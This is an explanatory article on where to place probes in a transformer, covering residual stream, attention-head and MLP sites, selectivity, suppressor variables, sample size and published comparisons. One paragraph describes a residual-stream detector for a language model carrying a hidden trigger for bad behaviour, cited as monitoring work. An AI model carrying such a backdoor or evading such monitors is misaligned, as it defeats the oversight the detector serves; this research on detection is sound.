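# Probing the residual stream versus attention-head and MLP outputs

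## The places inside a transformer that a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. If a probe can use these numbers to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true, then the numbers encode that property in a form the probe can use. Most current language models are transformers, which compute many different vectors for each piece of text, so anyone who trains a probe has to pick one. The point in the network whose activations the probe reads is the probe's *site*.

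The main choice is whether a probe reads a running total or a single contribution before the model adds it to that total. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. It then keeps one vector per token position, and in most models each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself but every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back.

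### One token position through one block

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, serves as an example here. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. Each layer, also called a block, has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

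At the start of layer ℓ, the model normalises a copy of the residual stream vector at token position *i*, rescaling it to a standard size. Llama divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The attention heads take this rescaled copy as input, and the stream itself is unchanged.

Each head computes a short *value vector* for position *i* and for every position before it, then takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights come from comparing a query computed at position *i* with a key computed at each of these positions. The head multiplies the average by its own output matrix to bring it to the width of the stream, and the block adds the results of all 32 heads to the stream. The MLP takes a normalised copy of the new sum, expands it to a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back down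 to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the stream.

In symbols, with N₁ and N₂ for the two normalisation steps and the layer index left off the weights:

$$\bar{x}_i = N_1(x_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad z_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\, W_V^{h}\, \bar{x}_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^{h}\, z_i^{h}$$

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i$$

$$\tilde{x}_i = N_2(x_i^{\text{mid}}), \qquad m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,\tilde{x}_i) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,\tilde{x}_i), \qquad f_i = W_{\text{down}}\, m_i$$

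$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + f_i$$

Here A is the matrix of attention weights, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The MLP multiplies two branches together, a "gated" design called SwiGLU, whereas older transformers apply one nonlinear function to one projection. Only attention moves information between positions, since the MLP processes each position separately.

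Because both updates are additions, the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and every earlier update. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream that leaves the last layer is a sum of 1,057 vectors: the embedding, 1,024 vectors from attention heads and 32 from MLPs. Many papers omit the normalisations N₁ and N₂ from the equations. The usual justification, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear map whose learned part can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a rescaling.

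Some models depart from this layout. In a parallel block, such as GPT-J's, attention and the MLP both take the same normalised copy of the incoming stream and the block adds their outputs together, so there is no intermediate sum. In a block that normalises after each sublayer, such as BERT's, the model rescales the sum itself, so the stream is no longer a plain total of the layers' outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models consistently normalise before each sublayer.

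### The sites and their sizes

A probe can read any intermediate quantity in the equations. For each one, the table gives its size at one token position in Llama-3.1-8B and the number of such vectors the whole model computes at that position.

| Site | Symbol | What it is | Numbers in the vector | Vectors per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | x | the running sum, before, between or after the two sublayers | 4,096 | 65 |
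| Normalised stream | x̄, x̃ | the rescaled copy that a sublayer takes as input | 4,096 | 64 |
| Head output | z | one head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the output projection | 128 | 1,024 |
| Head write | W_O z | what one head adds to the stream | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | a | the sum of all head writes in one layer | 4,096 | 32 |
| MLP activation | m | the wide hidden vector inside the MLP | 14,336 | 32 |
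| MLP output | f | what the MLP adds to the stream | 4,096 | 32 |

*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the head width and the MLP width of 14,336 for Llama-3.1-8B in a configuration table, and Meta's own paper also gives the MLP width. The model has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. This matters when comparing heads, because those four average the same value vectors and differ only in the weights they give them.

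The vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream has 4,096 entries, but it is the product of a fixed matrix and a 128-entry vector, so all the vectors one head adds lie in a space of at most 128 dimensions.

"The residual stream at layer 15" is ambiguous because the stream can be read before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP. Most studies read it after the MLP. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, probed all of these points for the grammatical structure of sentences. In both BERT-base and GPT-2, the best of 26 points was in the eighth block, between attention and the MLP. Probing only the output of each block would miss it.

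The same group compared probes on GPT-2's raw stream with probes on the normalised stream and found little difference. In principle, the choice can matter. GPT-2 normalises a vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned shift. A linear probe can reproduce all of this with its own weights except the division, which differs from token to token. The best probe on the raw stream recovered 77.55% of the links in the sentences' grammatical trees, against 77.41% for the best probe on the normalised stream. Gaps above 1.5 percentage points appeared only in the deepest part of the network, where the raw stream grows sharply in size. This result covers one small model and one kind of probe, but it suggests that the choice between the raw and normalised streams usually matters little.

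The terms for attention are much more confusing. Papers use "attention output" and "head output" both for what heads compute before the output projection and for what reaches the stream after it. Elhage and colleagues call the 128-number vector before projection the "result vector" and the projected one the "output vector". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "attention head output" for the projected vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also mean the projected vector in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, where they list "head output" at the full width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use the phrase for the vectors before projection when they describe the original implementation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses both meanings in one background section. Its formula for a head's output contains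 no output matrix, but a few lines later the head outputs are vectors in the space of the stream.

The size of a vector doesn't always identify which activation a probe read. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 attention heads with 128-dimensional outputs. Standard code joins these end to end into a 4,096-dimensional vector, then multiplies it by an output matrix to produce the attention output, which is also 4,096-dimensional. Each head has its own 128 entries in the joined vector, whereas every entry of the attention output mixes all 32 heads. A study that reports a probe on "the 4,096-dimensional attention output" could have used either vector, and readers can find out which only from its code or equations.

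### Linear probes, held-out accuracy and selectivity

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number at the site by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and turns the total into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where *h* is the vector at the site, *W* and *b* are what the probe learns, and *g* turns scores into probabilities (or does nothing, if the target is a quantity and not a class). The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

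Suppose a probe is trained to tell nouns from verbs at a site whose activation has just two numbers. For "walk" in "a long walk", the model produces the activation (2, −1). The trained probe has weights (0.5, −1) and a constant of −0.5, so its score is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) − 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid function converts this score to a probability of about 82% that the word is a noun. The arithmetic is the same at a real site, but with 128 weights for a head output and 4,096 for the residual stream.

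With that many weights, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so researchers test it on sentences outside the training set. Its accuracy on those sentences, called *held-out accuracy*, is the usual measure of *decodability*, which is how well a given kind of probe predicts a property from a given site.

Held-out accuracy still leaves a loophole. "Walk" turns up in the test sentences as well as in the training sentences, and a probe could simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, with no help from anything the model worked out about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, and keep that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might become a noun everywhere, and "quickly" a verb. Then train an identical probe on these *control labels*.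 They have nothing to do with grammar, so the new probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Their measurements on ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, show that two probes with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in selectivity. On a task with 45 parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear rules, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising arbitrary labels.

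Ranking sites by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because it is easier to read there. A half-point difference in accuracy between two sites is therefore weak evidence that one of them represents the property better.

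Linear probes are the sensible default on this evidence, though they can miss some information. In a test of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang take this gap as a sign that some information about sentence structure is present but the bilinear probe can't extract it. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a site lacks the property.

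Control labels have their critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this one: a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it can only ever be one of them, so the control is a task for a pure memoriser and looks little like language. The objection is fair, and it means that selectivity measures resistance to one particular shortcut. Other tasks offer other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control here shuffled the real labels among states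 at the same position. Selectivity stayed positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on, with averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. (The scale is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.)

### What the choice of site is for

The best site to probe depends on the probe's purpose. Researchers use probes for three rather different purposes, often citing the same accuracy figures for all of them.

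One purpose of probing is prediction. Someone who builds a monitor for a deployed model wants the most reliable detector and may not care how the model produces what the detector picks up. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built from the residual stream of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. It used only the difference between the average activations of two sets of simple question-and-answer prompts, and it picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. For this purpose, held-out performance is nearly all that matters, ideally measured on data unlike the training set.

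Another use of probing is to choose a target for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. A probe can quickly rank hundreds of heads to find the best-scoring candidates. These candidates still have to be judged by how much steering them changes the model's behaviour, because a property can be easy to read at a site where steering has little effect.

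The most demanding aim of probing is to find where the model computes a property. A probe can decode a property accurately at a site even if the model computed it several layers earlier or no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing, and they treat probe results as hypotheses to test by intervention. One such intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from another input to see whether the output changes accordingly. Attention heads and MLPs all take their input from a residual stream that already holds what earlier layers wrote, which complicates the search even at their outputs. These outputs seem the natural sites to probe for this purpose because each comes from a single identifiable component.

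## What a probe can gain or lose by reading a part instead of the sum

Some differences between sites follow from the block equations alone, before anyone trains a probe. Let $u_0$ be the embedding at one token position and $u_1, \dots, u_K$ the vectors that attention heads and MLPs have added there so far. The residual stream is their sum, so a linear probe with weights *w* computes

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w \cdot u_k$$

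Suppose a researcher instead lays the same vectors side by side, as one very long vector, and trains a linear probe on that. This probe can learn different weights for each write:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k \cdot u_k$$

A probe on the stream is equivalent to a probe on all the earlier writes that must use the same weights for each one. With unlimited training data, it can at best match a probe that can weight each write differently.

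*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* writes the same identity as a matrix of sublayer outputs multiplied by a vector of ones, and points out that each write depends nonlinearly on the writes before it. The identity therefore describes what a probe reads from a finished computation, but not how later writes would change if someone changed an earlier one.

The restriction matters because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the writes combined. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the stream is the sum of 1,024 head writes of at most 128 dimensions each, 32 MLP outputs of 4,096 and one embedding of 4,096. Together these could fill 266,240 dimensions, 65 times the stream's 4,096. The real loss is smaller because the writes overlap a great deal, but the sum can still hide two kinds of thing.

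The sum can hide a write that a later component cancels. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier writes, reading what the stream holds along a direction and writing its negative, perhaps to free up space. The sum can also hide which component wrote what. If two heads write the values *a* and *b* along the same direction, each either +1 or −1, the stream holds only *a* + *b* along it. That total is zero whenever they disagree, and no probe can then recover which head wrote the +1 unless that information also appears along another direction.

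A few recent models don't keep a plain sum. In Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, each layer takes as input a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. The weights come from comparing a learned query with each of those outputs, so they change from token to token. A probe on that input computes $\sum_k \alpha_k\, w \cdot u_k$. It still applies one direction *w* to every write, but the weight $\alpha_k$ now scales each write's contribution. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model with a block version of this design, which sums outputs within groups of four transformer blocks and takes the weighted average over the groups. In such a model each sublayer has its own mixture as input, so "the residual stream at layer 15" is no longer a running total.

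### A numerical example

Suppose an attention head writes a label *y* along some direction of the residual stream. The label is +1 or −1, equally often, and the write includes standard normal noise ε. A probe on the head's output reads *y* + ε and guesses the label from its sign. It is right with probability Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *t*.

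A probe on the stream reads the same direction, but earlier layers have left unrelated content *c* there, with a standard deviation of 3, so the probe reads *y* + ε + *c*. Because ε and *c* are independent, their variances add. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/3.16), or 62%.

This looks like a clear win for the head, but the earlier layers may have written *c* along another direction as well. The probe then has two readings to work with:

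$$r_1 = y + \varepsilon + c, \qquad r_2 = c, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = y + \varepsilon$$

With weights of 1 and −1, the probe is back at 84%. The reading $r_2$ is useless alone because it has no relation to the label. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best weights for a two-feature problem of this kind. The formula also covers a noisy copy of *c*. If $r_2$ carries noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe subtracts only 0.9 of $r_2$ and reaches 77%. The probe's accuracy therefore depends less on how much unrelated content the stream holds than on how well the probe can read that content somewhere else.

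A probe on the stream can also be more accurate than a probe on one part. An earlier layer may have written the label, while the current head attends to something else and carries none of it. The head probe then scores 50% and the stream probe 84%. This may partly explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found lower accuracy on attention outputs than on the stream at nearly all depths. If the earlier layer and the head both write the label, each with its own noise, the sum averages the noise, and the stream probe is more accurate than a probe on either part.

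| What lies along the probed direction | Probe on the head write | Probe on the stream |
|---|---|---|
| The head's label and its noise only | 84% | 84% |
| The same, plus unrelated content | 84% | 62% |
| The same, with an exact copy of that content elsewhere | 84% | 84% |
| The same, with a noisy copy elsewhere | 84% | 77% |
| A label from an earlier layer, none from the head | 50% | 84% |
| The label from both, with independent noise | 84% | 92% |
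| A label from an earlier layer, which the head cancels | 84% | 50% |

The way a researcher finds the weights matters too. Some probes skip the fitting and use the mean-difference direction, the vector from one class average to the other. In the example, the averages of $(r_1, r_2)$ are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this direction ignores $r_2$ and the probe stays at 62%. The best weights, a classical result of R. A. Fisher's that *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) restates, are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Here μ is half the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. With the numbers above,

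$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same two sites can therefore look very different under a mean-difference probe and nearly identical under a fitted one.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same subtraction to show that a large probe weight doesn't mean that a feature carries the signal. The two weights are equal in size, but only $r_1$ contains the label. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations corrects this, and Wilming and colleagues show that the result is zero for the suppressor, the feature without the label. This product is therefore a better guide than the raw probe weights to the direction along which a model writes a label.

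### Why an MLP cannot add information

In a block that runs attention and then the MLP, the MLP output $f_i$ depends only on $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, the stream at the same position after attention. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives for any label *y*

$$I(y;\, f_i) \le I(y;\, x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple: a decoder with access to the stream could always run the MLP itself. The MLP in fact starts with slightly less than the stream holds, because normalisation discards the length of the vector.

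When a linear probe does better on an MLP output than on the stream just before it, the MLP has made information about the label that was already in the stream easier to read. Suppose the stream holds two values, *a* and *b*, along separate directions, each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. No linear probe on the stream can classify all four combinations correctly, because the two matching cases sit at opposite corners of a square. But two MLP neurons can compute max(0, *a* + *b*) and max(0, −*a* − *b*), which add up to 2 when the values match and 0 when they don't. If the MLP writes that sum along a new direction, a linear probe on its output can classify all four correctly.

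Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, also observed that deeper layers of an image classifier can't hold more information about the picture than earlier ones, yet linear classifiers work better on the deeper layers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea as *usable information*, the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information but no mutual information. Probe accuracy measures usable information, so it can rise from one site to the next even where mutual information can't.

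*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how much such a gap can depend on the probe. The models in that study turn a sentence into a few seconds of human movement by removing noise in steps. At each step, they use their own layers and the noisy input to compute an estimate of the finished movement. A linear probe on one layer predicted how well balanced the finished movement would be with an R² of 0.850 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for). Calculating the balance directly from the estimate gave an R² of only 0.784, so the layer seemed to hold information that the estimate lacked. But when Ghorbani tuned flexible readouts equally carefully for both, the R² was 0.889 for the estimate and 0.863 for the layer. Giving a readout the layer as well as the estimate did not improve the prediction.

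That last step is conditional probing, from the 2021 paper *Conditional probing* by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues. It compares a probe on a baseline alone with a probe on the baseline and the site together. For an MLP, it would compare a probe on the incoming stream with a probe on both the stream and the MLP output. Any gain measures what the MLP has made easier for that kind of probe to read. With unlimited data the gain can't be negative, because the larger probe could give the extra inputs zero weight. Ghorbani therefore treats a negative result as a sign that the larger probe had too few examples.

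The same-position bound does not apply to attention, because attention brings in information from other positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", the stream at "cabinet" initially has no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A head that attends from "cabinet" to "keys" can write "plural" there, and a probe on its output can then beat any probe on the stream that entered the layer at that position. The bound for attention involves the streams at every position the head can attend to. Attention adds no information beyond what is in the whole text either. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's representations contain exactly the information in the original sentence, though they are much more useful in practice.

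A property also tends to stay linear when a head moves it from one position to another. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) derive this from the head's equation in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. If the normalised stream at the source position holds a property along a direction *d*, the head writes it along $W_O W_V d$ in every context, and the attention weights change only how much of it arrives. A linear probe can still find the property at the destination unless the head's matrices send *d* to zero or something else there obscures it.

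### When head outputs and the attention output are equivalent

Within one layer, the choice between head outputs and the attention output can make no difference at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output is *a* = $W_O z$, where *z* is the joined vector of all 32 head outputs and $W_O$ is a square matrix. If $W_O$ is invertible, as trained square matrices nearly always are in the strict sense, then any linear probe *v* on the joined vector has an exact counterpart on the attention output:

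$$v \cdot z = (W_O^{-\top} v) \cdot a$$

The reverse also holds. The two probes give every input the same score, so their best accuracies are equal with unlimited data and no penalty on the weights.

The attention output is a sum of 32 head writes, but each write can be recovered from it when the output matrix is invertible. Each write lies in a space of at most 128 dimensions, and 32 × 128 = 4,096, the width of the stream, so the 32 spaces fit without overlapping. A probe on a single head then can't beat the best probe on its whole layer's attention output, because it is equivalent to a probe on *z* that gives the other 31 heads zero weight. A sum over several layers can still hide its parts, because together the writes can need more than 4,096 dimensions.

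In some models, the output matrix is not square. With 32 heads of width 128 and a stream of width 2,560, for example, the matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 2,560 and must erase at least 1,536 dimensions of what the heads computed. A probe on the joined head outputs can find properties in those dimensions that never reach the stream. If the joined vector is narrower than the stream, the matrix need not erase anything, and the attention output occupies only part of the stream's space.

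Even a square matrix can come close to erasing some directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* using the *effective rank*, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses from how evenly the vectors spread over them. In Llama-3.1-8B and several other models, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full width, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They traced much of the attention outputs' lower rank to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions of the joined head outputs far more than others. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, only 74.7% of the attention output's dimensions varied more than 1% as much as the dimension that varied most, and 1% is roughly the rounding error of the 16-bit format bfloat16.

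A probe can recover a property from a direction that the matrix has shrunk a hundredfold, but only with weights a hundred times larger and only if rounding hasn't destroyed the signal. So the equivalence is exact in theory but rather weak in practice. This may help explain why Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, got better few-shot accuracy from separate head writes than from the undivided attention state.

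### Width, sample size and scale

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed unlimited data. With limited data, a wide site is at a disadvantage even if it holds the label as clearly as a narrow one. A linear probe with *d* weights and a constant can fit any labels on *d* + 1 examples, provided the examples are affinely independent. That is 129 examples for a head output and 4,097 for the stream, so a stream probe's perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples is not evidence that the stream holds the label.

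The cost on held-out data is easy to estimate for a simple case. Suppose a site has *d* dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and the class averages lie one unit either side of their midpoint. A probe that knows the right direction scores 84% at any width. A mean-difference probe has to estimate the direction from *n* examples, and each dimension contributes a small error with variance 1/*n*. Its accuracy comes to about

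$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}}\right)$$

With 1,000 training examples, a probe scores 83% on a head output and 67% on the stream. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 84% and 80%. A study with 1,000 examples could therefore report a 16-point advantage for heads that is due entirely to their having fewer dimensions.

Width hurts a probe less with real activations than in this model, because real activations vary mostly along relatively few directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations with 8,192 numbers had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. But to subtract unrelated content, as in the numerical example, the probe must learn how directions vary together, and a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 4,096 examples isn't even invertible. With little data, a probe on the stream may never learn the subtraction, in which case a probe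 on a head that carries the label without the unrelated content will do better.

Ghorbani found such a reversal. In a pilot with 64 prompts, a single number (the balance calculated from the model's estimate) beat a linear probe on 512 activations, with an R² of 0.832 against 0.814. The layer probe overtook it only somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. A ranking of sites is much more convincing if it holds at several training sizes. Using narrow head outputs reduces the sampling problem but doesn't remove it, since picking the best of 1,024 head probes can reward luck.

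Most probes are also trained with a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which keeps them from fitting chance patterns but makes the result depend on scale. If a site's activations are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to give the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times larger. Activation scale varies a lot within a transformer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how the stream's magnitude grows with depth in models that normalise before each sublayer, so any one layer's share of it shrinks.

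In the numerical example, suppose the probe minimises its average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of its squared weights. When $r_2$ is a full-sized copy of the unrelated content, the probe subtracts nearly all of that content and reaches 84% accuracy. A copy thirty times smaller contains the same information, but the probe would need a weight about thirty times larger on $r_2$ to cancel the content, and the added penalty would outweigh the reduction in error. The probe therefore removes only about 9% of the content, and its accuracy is 63%.

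A fair comparison should therefore tune the penalty separately for each site, on data outside the test set. Dividing all of a site's activations by one constant also helps by bringing the sites to a similar scale. Many studies go further and standardise every coordinate separately, as *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) does for the stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Brzozowski and Chung object in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that this treats the stream's coordinates as meaningful when they are arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that interact with it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but it would change the standardised activations and could change a penalised probe's result. The objection is sound for the stream, though tuning the penalty should limit the effect.

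### Why cosine similarity cannot rank sites

Some comparisons use no probe and instead measure how similar the average activations of two classes are, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is a poor guide to decodability because the angle depends on where the origin is.

Suppose all activations at a site share a large average *m*, and the two classes lie at *m* + δ and *m* − δ, with δ at right angles to *m*. Then

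$$\cos = \frac{|m|^2 - |\delta|^2}{|m|^2 + |\delta|^2}$$

If *m* has length 10 and δ has length 1, the cosine is 0.98 and the classes look almost identical. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 along δ, a linear probe still classifies 98% of examples correctly, because its constant term cancels the contribution of *m*. At another site with the same δ and noise but an *m* of length 1, the cosine is 0. Ranking sites by cosine gap would put the second site far ahead, although the probe is equally accurate at both.

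Shared averages like this are common. Brzozowski and Chung grouped residual stream activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine similarity between centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean from the activations. In the vision model DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

Subtracting the mean removes this distortion, but the cosine between class averages still doesn't measure decodability. With two classes, the centered averages point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 at every site where they differ at all, however noisy the activations are. The cosine leaves out the spread of activations within each class, which affects a probe's held-out accuracy.

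Comparing the weight vectors of two probes raises a related problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary cosine similarity between probes for different kinds of truthfulness only partly predicted how well each probe worked on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it predicted this almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary added noise to the ordinary cosine but had almost no effect on the probes' predictions.

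## Measured differences between attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Whole sublayers are the easiest sites to compare because each layer has only one attention output and one MLP output to set against the residual stream. Published results seem to conflict. For single words in language models, probes on the stream do much better than probes on attention outputs. For images, the best site is usually inside the MLP, and for whole texts it is a normalised copy of the stream. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the probes had to predict and which tokens they read.

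### Word identity and inflection

In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (ACL, July 2026), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). Their English data contained about 55,000 words in context, 70% of them for training, and the probes read the activations at each word's last token. The linear probe was a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.

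A linear probe predicted inflection from the residual stream at every depth, with accuracy between 0.897 and 0.982 in all the models tested on English. Word identity became harder to predict in deeper layers, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 0.864 at the first layer to 0.749 at the last in Llama-3-8B, and from 0.914 to 0.309 in DeBERTa-v3-Large.

In the middle layers, probes recovered word identity with an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from attention activations, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. Inflection remained readable from both, though probes on the stream were still more accurate.

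This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the block equations, because the embedding puts a word's identity into the stream at the start. An attention output contains that identity only if some head attends to the word's own position and copies it. Inflection, however, can be inferred from neighbouring words. After "two", a plural noun is likely, but thousands of nouns could follow. A head that attends to "two" can therefore help a probe choose among eight inflections without helping it much to choose among thousands of lemmas.

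Selectivity does not help much in judging the word-identity result. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, the stream probe had an accuracy of 0.796 and a selectivity of 0.146 for lemmas, compared with 0.974 and 0.482 for inflection. Low selectivity usually counts against a probe, but the lemma task is to recognise the word, and any probe that can do this will also do well on the control labels.

A bigger problem is that the attention site is ambiguous. *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes it as activations "averaged" across all the heads in a layer, which could mean either of two vectors. If the average is over head writes, after the output projection, it equals the attention output divided by the number of heads:

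$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z^h = \frac{a}{H}$$

That vector holds everything the attention output holds, at a smaller scale. If the average is over head outputs, before the projection, it is

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} z^h$$

which in Llama-3.1-8B has only 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A probe on it must give all 32 heads the same weights, although the tenth number in one head has no particular relation to the tenth number in another. Each head has its own output matrix, so one could rotate a head's value vectors and adjust its output matrix to match, leaving the model's behaviour the same but changing the average.

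If the average was taken before the projection, a linear probe had only 128 averaged values to tell thousands of lemmas apart. It would probably do badly even if the full attention output contained the word's identity, and the low accuracy would come mostly from the averaging. If the average was taken after the projection, the comparison is much more informative, although differences in scale still affect it because the ridge penalty was fixed at 0.01. The direction of the result is plausible either way, but the size of the gap isn't a safe estimate of how much less information a whole attention output contains.

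### Eight sites in one vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. Many ViTs also add a CLS token, an extra position whose final vector summarizes the image. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) probed the CLS token of one 86-million-parameter ViT at eight points in every block. The model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs. The probes classified images from 11 other datasets, some made up of ordinary photographs and others of blurred, noisy or hand-drawn images.

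The researchers reported the accuracy at the best layer for each dataset and site. The table shows four of the sites, with averages calculated from their full results.

| Dataset | Block output (stream) | Attention output | MLP activation | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 (photographs) | 92.07 | 91.98 | 85.30 | 89.98 |
| Flowers102 | 96.62 | 96.34 | 91.64 | 95.23 |
| Cifar10 with speckle noise | 59.80 | 61.85 | 63.35 | 58.00 |
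| Sketch | 32.99 | 30.95 | 34.90 | 28.45 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 69.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 64.5 |

The MLP output was the worst site to probe on 8 of the 11 datasets and the second worst on the other 3. On average, it scored 4.6 points below the residual stream. The attention output averaged 1.3 points below the residual stream and beat it on two of the noisy datasets.

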